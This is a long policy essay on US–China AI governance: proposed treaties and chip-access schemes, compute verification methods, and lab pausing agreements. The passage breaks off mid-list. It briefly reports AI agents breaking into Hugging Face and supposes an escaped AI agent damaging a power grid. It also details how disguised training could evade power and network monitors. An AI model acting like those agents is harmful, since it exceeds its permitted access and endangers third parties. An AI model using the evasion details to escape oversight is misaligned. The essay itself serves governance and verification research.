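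The Shenzhen summit produced one new understanding. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the two sides will have no text to consult if they later remember it differently.

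The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an escaped American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, a quick call might stop China from treating it as an attack. But the channel does almost nothing for compute governance. The United States announced its new rule on rented compute three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists three questions among those still to be settled: how the dialogue relates to chip export controls, how it should handle open-source models, and who should take part. Participation caused trouble when the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

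### A club for access to chips

In 2025 the policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposed making a country's access to chips depend on how it regulates AI. He models the proposal's two parts on the institutions that govern nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would inspect and certify national rules for frontier AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified rules could import advanced chips.

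A state that wanted to join would first pass rules for large training runs and data centres. These could include risk assessments, approval before training starts, regular reports on how data centres use their chips, and conditions on releasing a model. The agency would check that the rules met its standard and that the state applied them. The state could buy chips only while it held the agency's certificate.

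Under today's export controls, a buyer must satisfy the US Commerce Department, which can change its terms at any time and has done so twice this year. Under Belfield's scheme, every importer would face the same conditions, and an international body would decide who met them. The scheme also has a built-in penalty for a state that loses its certificate. The state keeps the chips it has, but they soon lose much of their value relative to everyone else's. At recent growth rates, a country that can add no chips will have about a sixth of its original share of compute after two years.

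The threat of an import ban is weaker against states that can get chips in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have supplied about a third of China's AI compute, and they would still have a strong motive to smuggle if the countries along their routes joined the club. China also makes some chips itself. The United States designs most of the leading chips, so a ban would be little threat to it.

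China's position in the club is the hardest problem. If the agency certifies China, Chinese companies can buy the chips that Washington now denies them, and the United States gives up its main way of staying ahead. If China can never qualify, the club just extends American export controls to more countries. Belfield's wider plan leans towards the American side, since it also includes a joint project by the United States and its allies to carry out frontier training runs. The club therefore seems better suited to bringing in the many countries that buy chips than to settling matters between the United States and China.

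### The MIRI draft: a ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty with much stricter limits. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is meant to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe developers do not know how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival, and that the ban should last until developers do, potentially for decades.

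The draft sorts training runs by size:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** prohibited.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed only with the coalition's approval and under its monitoring.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** free of any approval or monitoring.

These limits are low. Meta's 16,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would reach the prohibited level in under two days. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. A developer without approval could still train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, which takes 6 × 9 billion × 180 billion, or just under 10²² FLOP. People could also keep using existing models, because the draft restricts training new systems much more than running old ones.

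Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they consider setting a threshold too high far worse than setting it too low. The parties could change the thresholds during negotiations or after the treaty takes effect.

A ban on large training runs needs a limit on the size of unmonitored chip clusters. The draft sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary servers, and would require larger clusters to be registered and monitored. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, FLOP a second.

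| Size of training run | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited above this) | 2 years | 5 years |

The cluster limit therefore does little to enforce the lower threshold. Anyone with two servers could pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks without asking, and the coalition would have to find out some other way. The limit works much better for the ban, since few people would wait five years for a model that would be outdated by the time it was ready. But training at 8-bit precision, as some developers already do, would halve all the times in the table, because an H100 runs about twice as fast at that precision. Ten small clusters that worked together without losing speed would need a tenth of the time.

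Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. If efficiency tripled every year, the five years in the table would shrink to about three weeks after four years. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category presumably includes ways to train large models on scattered consumer hardware. The coalition would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. Of the four arrangements compared here, the MIRI draft deals most directly with algorithmic progress, but this ban is also its most intrusive rule, because it makes some ideas illegal to work on.

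An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body below it would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The Council could admit other states that have significant power or special leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can change the rules quickly. A separate clause covers disputes between the parties.

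Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up benefits of better AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections and surrender the American lead. They also say that the political will for it does not exist yet, so they describe a staged version that builds up from present conditions to the full treaty.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a detailed story about the next 14 years, offered as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

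Plan A differs from the MIRI draft in what it slows and for how long. The two governments deliberately slow improvements in algorithms but let data centres keep growing, so most of the remaining progress comes from additional compute. Developers have to make their ideas public. One reader summarised the reasoning in the discussion of the announcement by saying that the treaty will probably collapse eventually, so the world should use the time before then to get research on controlling AI ahead of research on making it more capable. A temporary treaty is less demanding for governments than an indefinite ban, but it leaves less time to spare if the safety research takes longer than hoped.

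If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute will grow about 50,000-fold between mid-2026 and mid-2030. To spread the same growth over 14 years, the parties would have to hold it to a little over twofold a year. Either training compute or algorithmic progress alone would exceed that rate, so a plan like this must slow both, even if the parties keep building data centres. The calculation is crude, and the limits would have to be stricter if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

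Some readers would slow AI development differently. One proposed Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve at whatever pace that allowed. He thought it might give the world 15 to 30 more years in many cases. If the treaty failed, a world that had kept building data centres but held back its algorithms could advance very suddenly after one good idea, whereas a world short of chips would have to build them first.

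Another critic argued that Plan A does too little to stop knowledge spreading. He would allow only researchers with security clearance to see advanced work, with criminal penalties for passing it on. Otherwise, he expects researchers to find and publish a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. An author of the plan replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, though he was open to stricter rules if there were political support and a way to reduce the harm. A further reply was that if secrecy left only Washington and Beijing knowing of a very efficient method, each could run it in a hidden data centre, and neither could be sure that the other had not.

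The argument depends on whether a small group with few chips can find such a method. One participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make limits on compute much more effective. If he is wrong, publishing every idea is dangerous. The AI Futures Project itself considers the question open. It also presents a stricter alternative, Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years, and one author said Plan S might even be the better plan.

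### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Members | What states must do | Duration | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel and dialogue | United States and China | Meet to exchange views; set up a line for incident alerts | No end date | The two governments, with no joint body announced |
| Belfield's chip-access club | Any state that regulates frontier AI to the agreed standard | Regulate large training runs and data centres; accept certification; refuse chips to uncertified states | No end date | International AI Agency |
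| MIRI draft | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP; require approval from 10²²; register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; restrict some research | Until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially decades | Executive Council, with a technical body |
| Plan A | Led by the United States and China | Slow algorithmic progress; make AI research public | Delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | The American and Chinese governments take the lead |

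### Why other countries would join

Countries that stay outside an agreement matter more when its limit on training is stricter. At 40 per cent of full speed, 80 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so any country outside the agreement with a small university cluster could do training that the MIRI draft forbids its members. A ban at 10²⁶ FLOP would be harder for outsiders to undermine, because reaching that limit within a year would take about 8,000 chips.

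Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up. So a treaty between the two countries would gain some time on its own, but not the decades that MIRI wants.

Most countries might give up little by joining, because few of them have a company that trains models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and their citizens could keep using existing AI. In return, Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while Belfield would offer the chips themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons similarly promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Under the MIRI draft, countries that refuse to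 join could face export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

These offers depend on the leading powers being willing to share. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he holds to this, the United States will have less to offer countries that want computing capacity at home, and those countries will have more reason to buy from China when it has chips to spare.

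Some third countries could reasonably ask for a vote as well as access, because a chip agreement would work badly without the Netherlands, Taiwan and the other hosts of the chip supply chain. The MIRI draft allows for this by letting the Council admit states with special leverage, but the two founders would decide whether to admit them.

### The danger of concentrated power

An organisation that can decide who trains AI has a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues gave an otherwise favourable account of compute governance, but warned that badly designed controls could centralise power and threaten privacy. Under the MIRI draft, for example, two governments would set the limits for everyone, approve or reject each mid-sized training run, and know the location of almost every significant group of AI chips. Officials in each country would also gain the authority to question researchers about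 their work.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but argue that the present course is worse because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence could gain more power than any inspection agency. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the treaty would stop it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible would see the treaty as creating a powerful authority to prevent something that was not going to happen soon, if at all.

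The objection also applies more strongly to the Council's power to approve projects between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP than to the flat ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban covers all laboratories, including American and Chinese ones, so the Council has no permissions to grant. When approving projects, however, officials could favour their own countries' companies or reject a foreign rival's project for reasons unrelated to safety. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would reduce this risk, as would letting the technical body decide ordinary cases. Belfield's agency would have a similar power over certificates, although it would judge whole countries rather than individual projects.

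The power to end the ban may be the most dangerous one. Someone must decide that superintelligence has become safe to build, and the states that decide would be well placed to build it first. A larger Council would make it harder for two governments to make this decision alone, but it would also make it harder to lift the ban at all.

Plan A's requirement to publish research also offers some protection, because outsiders could see what the leading laboratories were working on. It would not reveal a secret government project.

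The obvious alternative to rule by two powers is the United Nations. Beijing officially wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A council of two would be less legitimate than the UN, though Washington might accept it sooner because the US would have a say in every decision.

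### Would Washington and Beijing each gain?

The American argument against a deal is that the leading country has the most to lose. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the September summit, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). He put the lead at a year or more and said some people put it at two years. In spring, CAISI estimated it at about eight months, and a lead that short is a weaker reason to refuse a deal. Bessent adds that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

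Supporters of an agreement answer that a lead does not protect anyone from an AI its developers cannot control. They can also point out that an American slowdown would slow the Chinese companies that learn from American models.

China has different reasons to hesitate. An equal limit on future training would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but it could also keep China in second place. Chinese commentators already object to nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia because China's arsenal is far smaller. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, sees the American position as an attempt to manage the risks jointly while keeping the US advantage. Beijing would have little reason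 to sign a treaty on those terms unless the risks worried it more than staying behind the United States.

A simple calculation helps separate these disagreements. Let winning the race be worth 1 to a state and losing it 0. Let *q* be the state's chance of winning, *p* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for everyone, and *V* how much worse that catastrophe would be than losing. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*q* − *pV*. Under an agreement, the two countries' shares of the benefits add up to 1, and the state gets its share *s* unless the other side cheats unnoticed and wins. If the chance of that is *d*, the agreement is worth (1 − *d*)*s*.

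Suppose that *p* and *d* are both 10 per cent, and that the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while China puts its own at 40 per cent, so at least one of them is too optimistic. If each considers defeat as bad as catastrophe (*V* = 0), the United States will require a share of at least 0.8 and China at least 0.4. No deal can satisfy both, because the shares add up to 1.2. If each thinks catastrophe is worse than defeat by as much as defeat is worse than victory (*V* = 1), the required shares fall to about 0.69 and 0.29, and a deal is just possible. The numbers are invented, and real benefits would not divide so neatly. But the example shows that two governments can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about a treaty, because one of them fears its rival more than the technology.

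This also explains why Trump's confidence in the American lead can help with talks but hinder a treaty. Chan thinks this confidence "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. Discussions commit him to little, but a binding limit would require him to give up a race he expects to win, and the surer he is of winning, the better the terms he will want. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and McGuire suspects that September's modest results are close to the most the relationship allows.

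A serious accident may change political leaders' minds about the risk, but cheating would remain a problem. If the chance of undetected cheating in the last example rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the smallest shares the two governments would accept rise to about 0.89 and 0.37. These again add up to more than 1, so no deal is possible, even though both governments fear catastrophe as much as before.

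## How compliance could be checked

In the last example, a higher chance of undetected cheating made a deal impossible. Better verification can lower that chance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could check. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that intelligence agencies will do secret work on the chips that inspectors want to monitor.

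In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must check that declared chips do only what their owners say and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones. They describe six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle reveal a violation by itself, but they expect that states could get around the first three until researchers have done much more work on them.

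### One declared data centre

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 16,000 H100s and promises to use it only for inference. A rival government will want evidence that does not depend on the word of the operator, who controls the building and the software. The table lists the steps inspectors could take to collect it. The readiness column is based mostly on Ansari, who graded 20 hardware mechanisms, and on Baker and colleagues for the methods that rely on people.

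| Step | What it shows | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Which chips exist and where they should be | The size and location of a country's computing capacity | Needs engineering, but no new science |
| Physical count | Whether the declared chips are there | The building's layout, equipment and security | Exists |
| Power measurement | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training | Patterns of activity, and possibly details of the models | Crude version exists; reliable version needs development |
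| Network measurement | What data entered or left | The amount of traffic, and its content if the design is poor | Needs development |
| Workload declaration | What the operator claims the chips did | Customers and research priorities | Exists as billing records; tamper-proof logs need development |
| Re-running a sample | Whether the claim is true of that sample | Model weights, code and data | Needs development |
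| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the reasons for them | Anything the staff know | Exists, but nobody knows how well it would work |

### Registering and counting the chips

A register assigns each chip an identity at the factory and tracks it through installation until it is destroyed. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so inspectors would have few plants to watch. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

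Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever answered is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that extracted this key could fake the chip's location.

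A visit is more reliable. Inspectors compare the chips with the register and install cameras to show that none leave. They could do this today, starting with a sample. The 16,000 chips would fill about 2,000 servers. If one server in 20 were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one gap at least 95 per cent of the time. If only ten were missing, the same check would find none of the gaps about three times in four. Those ten servers hold 80 chips, enough to reach the limit in the MIRI draft within a year, so a treaty with a limit that low would need a full count at every site.

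Some checks could be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It classes them as relatively well established but relatively invasive, since the auditor still sees inside the building.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Counting chips shows that they are present, but not what they are doing. Electricity use gives some indication, because in a large training run the chips switch about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Inference for many users doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

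Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the building's power supply. In simulations, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise the rhythm, the most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute readings, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. Small-scale tests suggested that the disguise would also require 93 to 267 per cent more compute for the same result. However, the power readings came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre, and other work with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

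A sensor on each chip gives a clearer signal but requires much closer access. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. It was less reliable when operators disguised training as inference. After being trained on other disguises, it caught three of four new ones at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. An extra rule aimed at that disguise raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. This suggests that inspectors can detect a disguise they know about, but a new one may work for a time.

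Readings from the chip's built-in sensors are easier to use but easier to fake, because the operator's own software reports them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached about 98 per cent accuracy with such readings, but only 43 per cent against the disguise that was hardest to detect.

Inspectors could also check network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. The tap would calculate a hash of the traffic, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash or, in practice, find other data that produce the same hash. The inspectors could therefore store the hashes without learning the contents of the traffic. Later they could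 pick any moment and ask to examine the original data from it in a protected facility, and the operator could not substitute other data.

Cankaya estimates in *Research Note* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of what they monitor. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would be harder. The device Cankaya and colleagues propose is still a schematic design.

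Inspectors could also restrict the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Customers' questions and the model's answers would fit through the slow connections, but the updates exchanged in a large training run would not. Ansari reports doubts about how long this will work, since newer methods can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

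### Declaring the work and re-running it

The operator also gives the inspectors a log of which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. The 16,000 chips supply 11.5 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can confirm how the operator used nearly all of those hours, few are left for a secret training run.

Chips could keep their own tamper-proof logs, but each government would then have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or could physically alter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. Chips could also be designed to start a large training run only after several parties approve it cryptographically, but he considers this more ambitious idea speculative.

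A declaration also makes sensors more useful, because inspectors can record sensor readings of the declared work and then watch for anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 GPU with a small language model. The software learned only from recordings of the chip idling and running inference. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

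The method depends on the quality of those first recordings. If they leave out a type of legitimate work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, and the inspectors can see that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be undeclared. He compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, where the hard part is proving that the warhead used as a reference is genuine.

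The strongest check on a log is to repeat some of the work it records. During a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors choose an interval, repeat the training from the saved copy at its start, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, they give the same model the same prompts and compare the outputs. Small numerical differences occur even when everyone is honest, so inspectors need a tolerance large enough to allow for them but too small to hide cheating.

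Re-running also helps inspectors interpret power readings. The energy needed for each operation varies, and the operator controls many of the causes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from tests on older A100 chips that power readings alone might not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's entire declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under tight restrictions, the most hidden work that could go undetected would fall to about 6 per cent of that capacity.

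If the same 6 per cent applied to the 16,000 H100s, the operator could hide up to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, but reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take over three years. The same inspections could therefore be good enough for a treaty with a high limit but nearly useless for one with a low limit.

### What the staff know

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no meter measures, such as a second set of records or an order to hide a project from inspectors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent if 200 people knew, but only 18 per cent if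 20 did. The chance could be far lower in a country that punishes informants and their families.

Interviewing staff makes it harder for them to hide violations by staying silent, since they must either tell the truth or lie consistently. Better lie detection might help, but a government could also abuse it against its own citizens. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host country's cooperation, but they are often unwilling to reveal how they got their information, so their findings may convince only their own government.

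### Inspection and secrecy

Every step gives inspectors information that the host might prefer to keep secret. A chip register shows a country's computing capacity, including its armed forces' share, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Sensors can also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have already used physical signals from chips to recover the designs and weights of AI models. A fast probe on each chip is better for inspection than a slow meter outside the building, but the host therefore has more reason to refuse it.

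Re-running is the hardest case because it requires the model, the code and the data. The usual proposal is to use a small data centre that both sides have checked and both guard. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes such a system, designed for states to add quickly to existing data centres. The working paper calls for cutting the trusted computers off from outside networks, repeating each check on several different machines and wiping memories. Baker and colleagues list building trusted clusters as an unsolved problem.

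Cryptography can reduce what inspectors need to see. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. Inspectors might learn only that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Both governments would still have to trust the equipment, and a flaw could hide a violation or leak a company's most valuable model.

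Even this may be too much for military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body use different methods at sensitive sites. If it could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. That would remove the need to know what the chips were doing, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China switching off its intelligence agencies' computers at a rival's request. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least make such confrontations rarer.

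### Why purpose is harder to check than quantity

Inspectors should be able to agree on how many chips a site has, but even with good data they may disagree about whether those chips are training a model. In reinforcement learning, for example, one site could run the model to generate attempts at a task, which is inference, while another uses those attempts to update the model. An agreement would have to specify whether the first site's work counts as training.

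Kimpson's monitor has the same problem. It flagged training runs that discarded every update, and so improved no model, as readily as runs that kept them. It also flagged undeclared non-AI work, so an alarm showed only that the chip was doing something that was not on the list.

Chips that can run models but not train them would make the distinction easier to enforce. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. Inspectors would need chips designed specifically to prevent training.

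Telling safety research from research that makes AI more capable is harder still, because the two can involve identical computations. Training a model to find security flaws helps both developers fix software and attackers break into it. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also more useful. Inspectors classifying such a project would need to read research plans, question staff and predict how people would use the results, and honest experts could disagree. This is a serious problem for Plan A, which would slow progress in algorithms while safety research continued.

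States could avoid some of these arguments by approving particular code and data in advance. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the work matched what both sides had approved, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives as an example of a claim they might check. But researchers change their code constantly, so they would have to either wait for permission or work under a broad approval that left room for abuse.

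### Undeclared sites

None of the steps so far reveals an undeclared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus on monitoring known sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations require less compute.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months, or 10²⁴ in three days. Under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, even 80 hidden chips would matter, and a building containing so few might look like any other from above.

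Records of who bought the chips help more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked for large sites using public information, so governments with customs records and intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Smugglers have also moved chips to China already, and the owners of those chips would have good reasons not to declare them when an agreement began.

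If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, untracked older chips would matter less over time. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a plant that makes frontier AI chips. To find existing chips, inspectors would depend on purchase records, unusual electricity use, informants and challenge inspections, which some older arms treaties also allow. A challenge inspection requires somebody to suspect a particular place, and the host may refuse or delay entry.

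Better technology at declared sites will not solve the problem of unknown data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a verification system, leaves them out of its scope and describes them as a very important problem that calls for political solutions more than technical ones. Better monitoring at declared sites also gives a cheater more reason to work elsewhere.

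### Field tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from single chips and simulations. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most useful trial under way. The company is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The equipment should show where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether they are doing the declared jobs. The institute will plan attacks on the system without Lucid reviewing them in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

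The project is meant to take 18 months, and Lucid reports no results yet. One of its goals is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error is small on 16 chips, but in a data centre with 16,000 it would equal the output of 1,600 chips. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

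Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of H200s, with taps on the network, but has not reported results. Lucid cites Amodo's review of the field, which says that nobody has started trying to break such systems and that the security of the computers used for re-running is behind schedule.

These are mostly Western projects, and a treaty would need methods that Chinese officials also trust. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification for AI. Even a successful European test might not persuade Beijing unless Chinese engineers could take the equipment apart and attack it.

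### False alarms

Suppose that inspectors check 200 sites once a month, using a test that wrongly flags a compliant site 1 per cent of the time. Their 2,400 checks a year would produce about 24 false alarms. If one real violation also occurs each year and the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the inspectors can expect 24.9 alarms a year, of which 0.9, or under 4 per cent, would be real.

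More frequent checks can produce more false alarms. In their simulations of whole data centres, Kimpson and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent for a day of readings. If inspectors used that test every day at all 200 sites, they would still get about 73 false alarms a year. Monitoring every chip separately would be unmanageable without some way to combine the readings. Kimpson's experiment had one false alarm per 8.8 hours, and at that rate 16,000 chips would produce more than 40,000 a day. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm on a single chip. In April, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

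A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. If inspectors acted only when two tests with the same error rates both raised an alarm, they would get about one false alarm every four years, and roughly three-quarters of their alarms would be real. But they would miss the real violation 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. The errors also may not be independent. For example, if an operator forgets to declare a new kind of job, both the power readings and the log will look wrong.

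After an alarm, inspectors may need to enter the building, question staff and re-run confidential work, and the host may suspect that they are using the alarm as an excuse to spy. If most alarms are false, governments will start to resist the follow-up visits or ignore the alarms. Kimpson compares an alarm to what nuclear inspectors call an anomaly, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

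Better sensors would reduce the number of disputes but not end them. Suppose the inspectors prove that 500 of the 16,000 chips trained an undeclared model for six days. At 40 per cent of full speed, this is about 10²³ FLOP, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft. The operator says that an engineer was testing repaired servers and forgot to log the job. A more accurate meter would not show whether he was telling the truth, whether the treaty excuses honest mistakes, or how certain the inspectors must be before they accuse a government of cheating.

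## Agreements between AI laboratories

A few companies do most frontier training, and most of them are American. They could agree with one another to slow down without waiting for a treaty. Several of their chief executives called for something like this in September, but none has announced a binding agreement.

### Why a laboratory will not slow down alone

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose between continuing at full speed and slowing down to work on safety. The table shows what a month is worth to each laboratory on an invented scale, with A's value first.

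| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose laboratories A and B can each continue or slow down. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by continuing than by slowing down. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives a real example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped.

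Letting the labs check each other's work would change the calculation. Suppose A and B agree to slow down for six months, and each will return to full speed as soon as it catches the other cheating. Keeping the promise is worth 3 a month, or 18 in total. Cheating from the first day is worth 4 a month until the other lab notices and 1 a month after that, so a lab gains from it only if it stays hidden for more than four months. With one month left, a lab gains if it can hide the cheating for more than about 20 days. A slowdown with a fixed end date is therefore weakest near the end, which is a reason to tie the end to a safety condition instead.

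The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by every company could create a similar repeated game, in which the companies slow down in small steps. It calls this arrangement very fragile because any one company could defect and restart the race.

The numbers in the table also depend on how much a company fears its own model. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning and slowed other work without waiting for anyone. Another such incident would have hurt OpenAI itself. A company has less reason to stop alone when the danger comes from the whole industry's speed and its rivals will carry on.

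### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous test result at one company should stop certain work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

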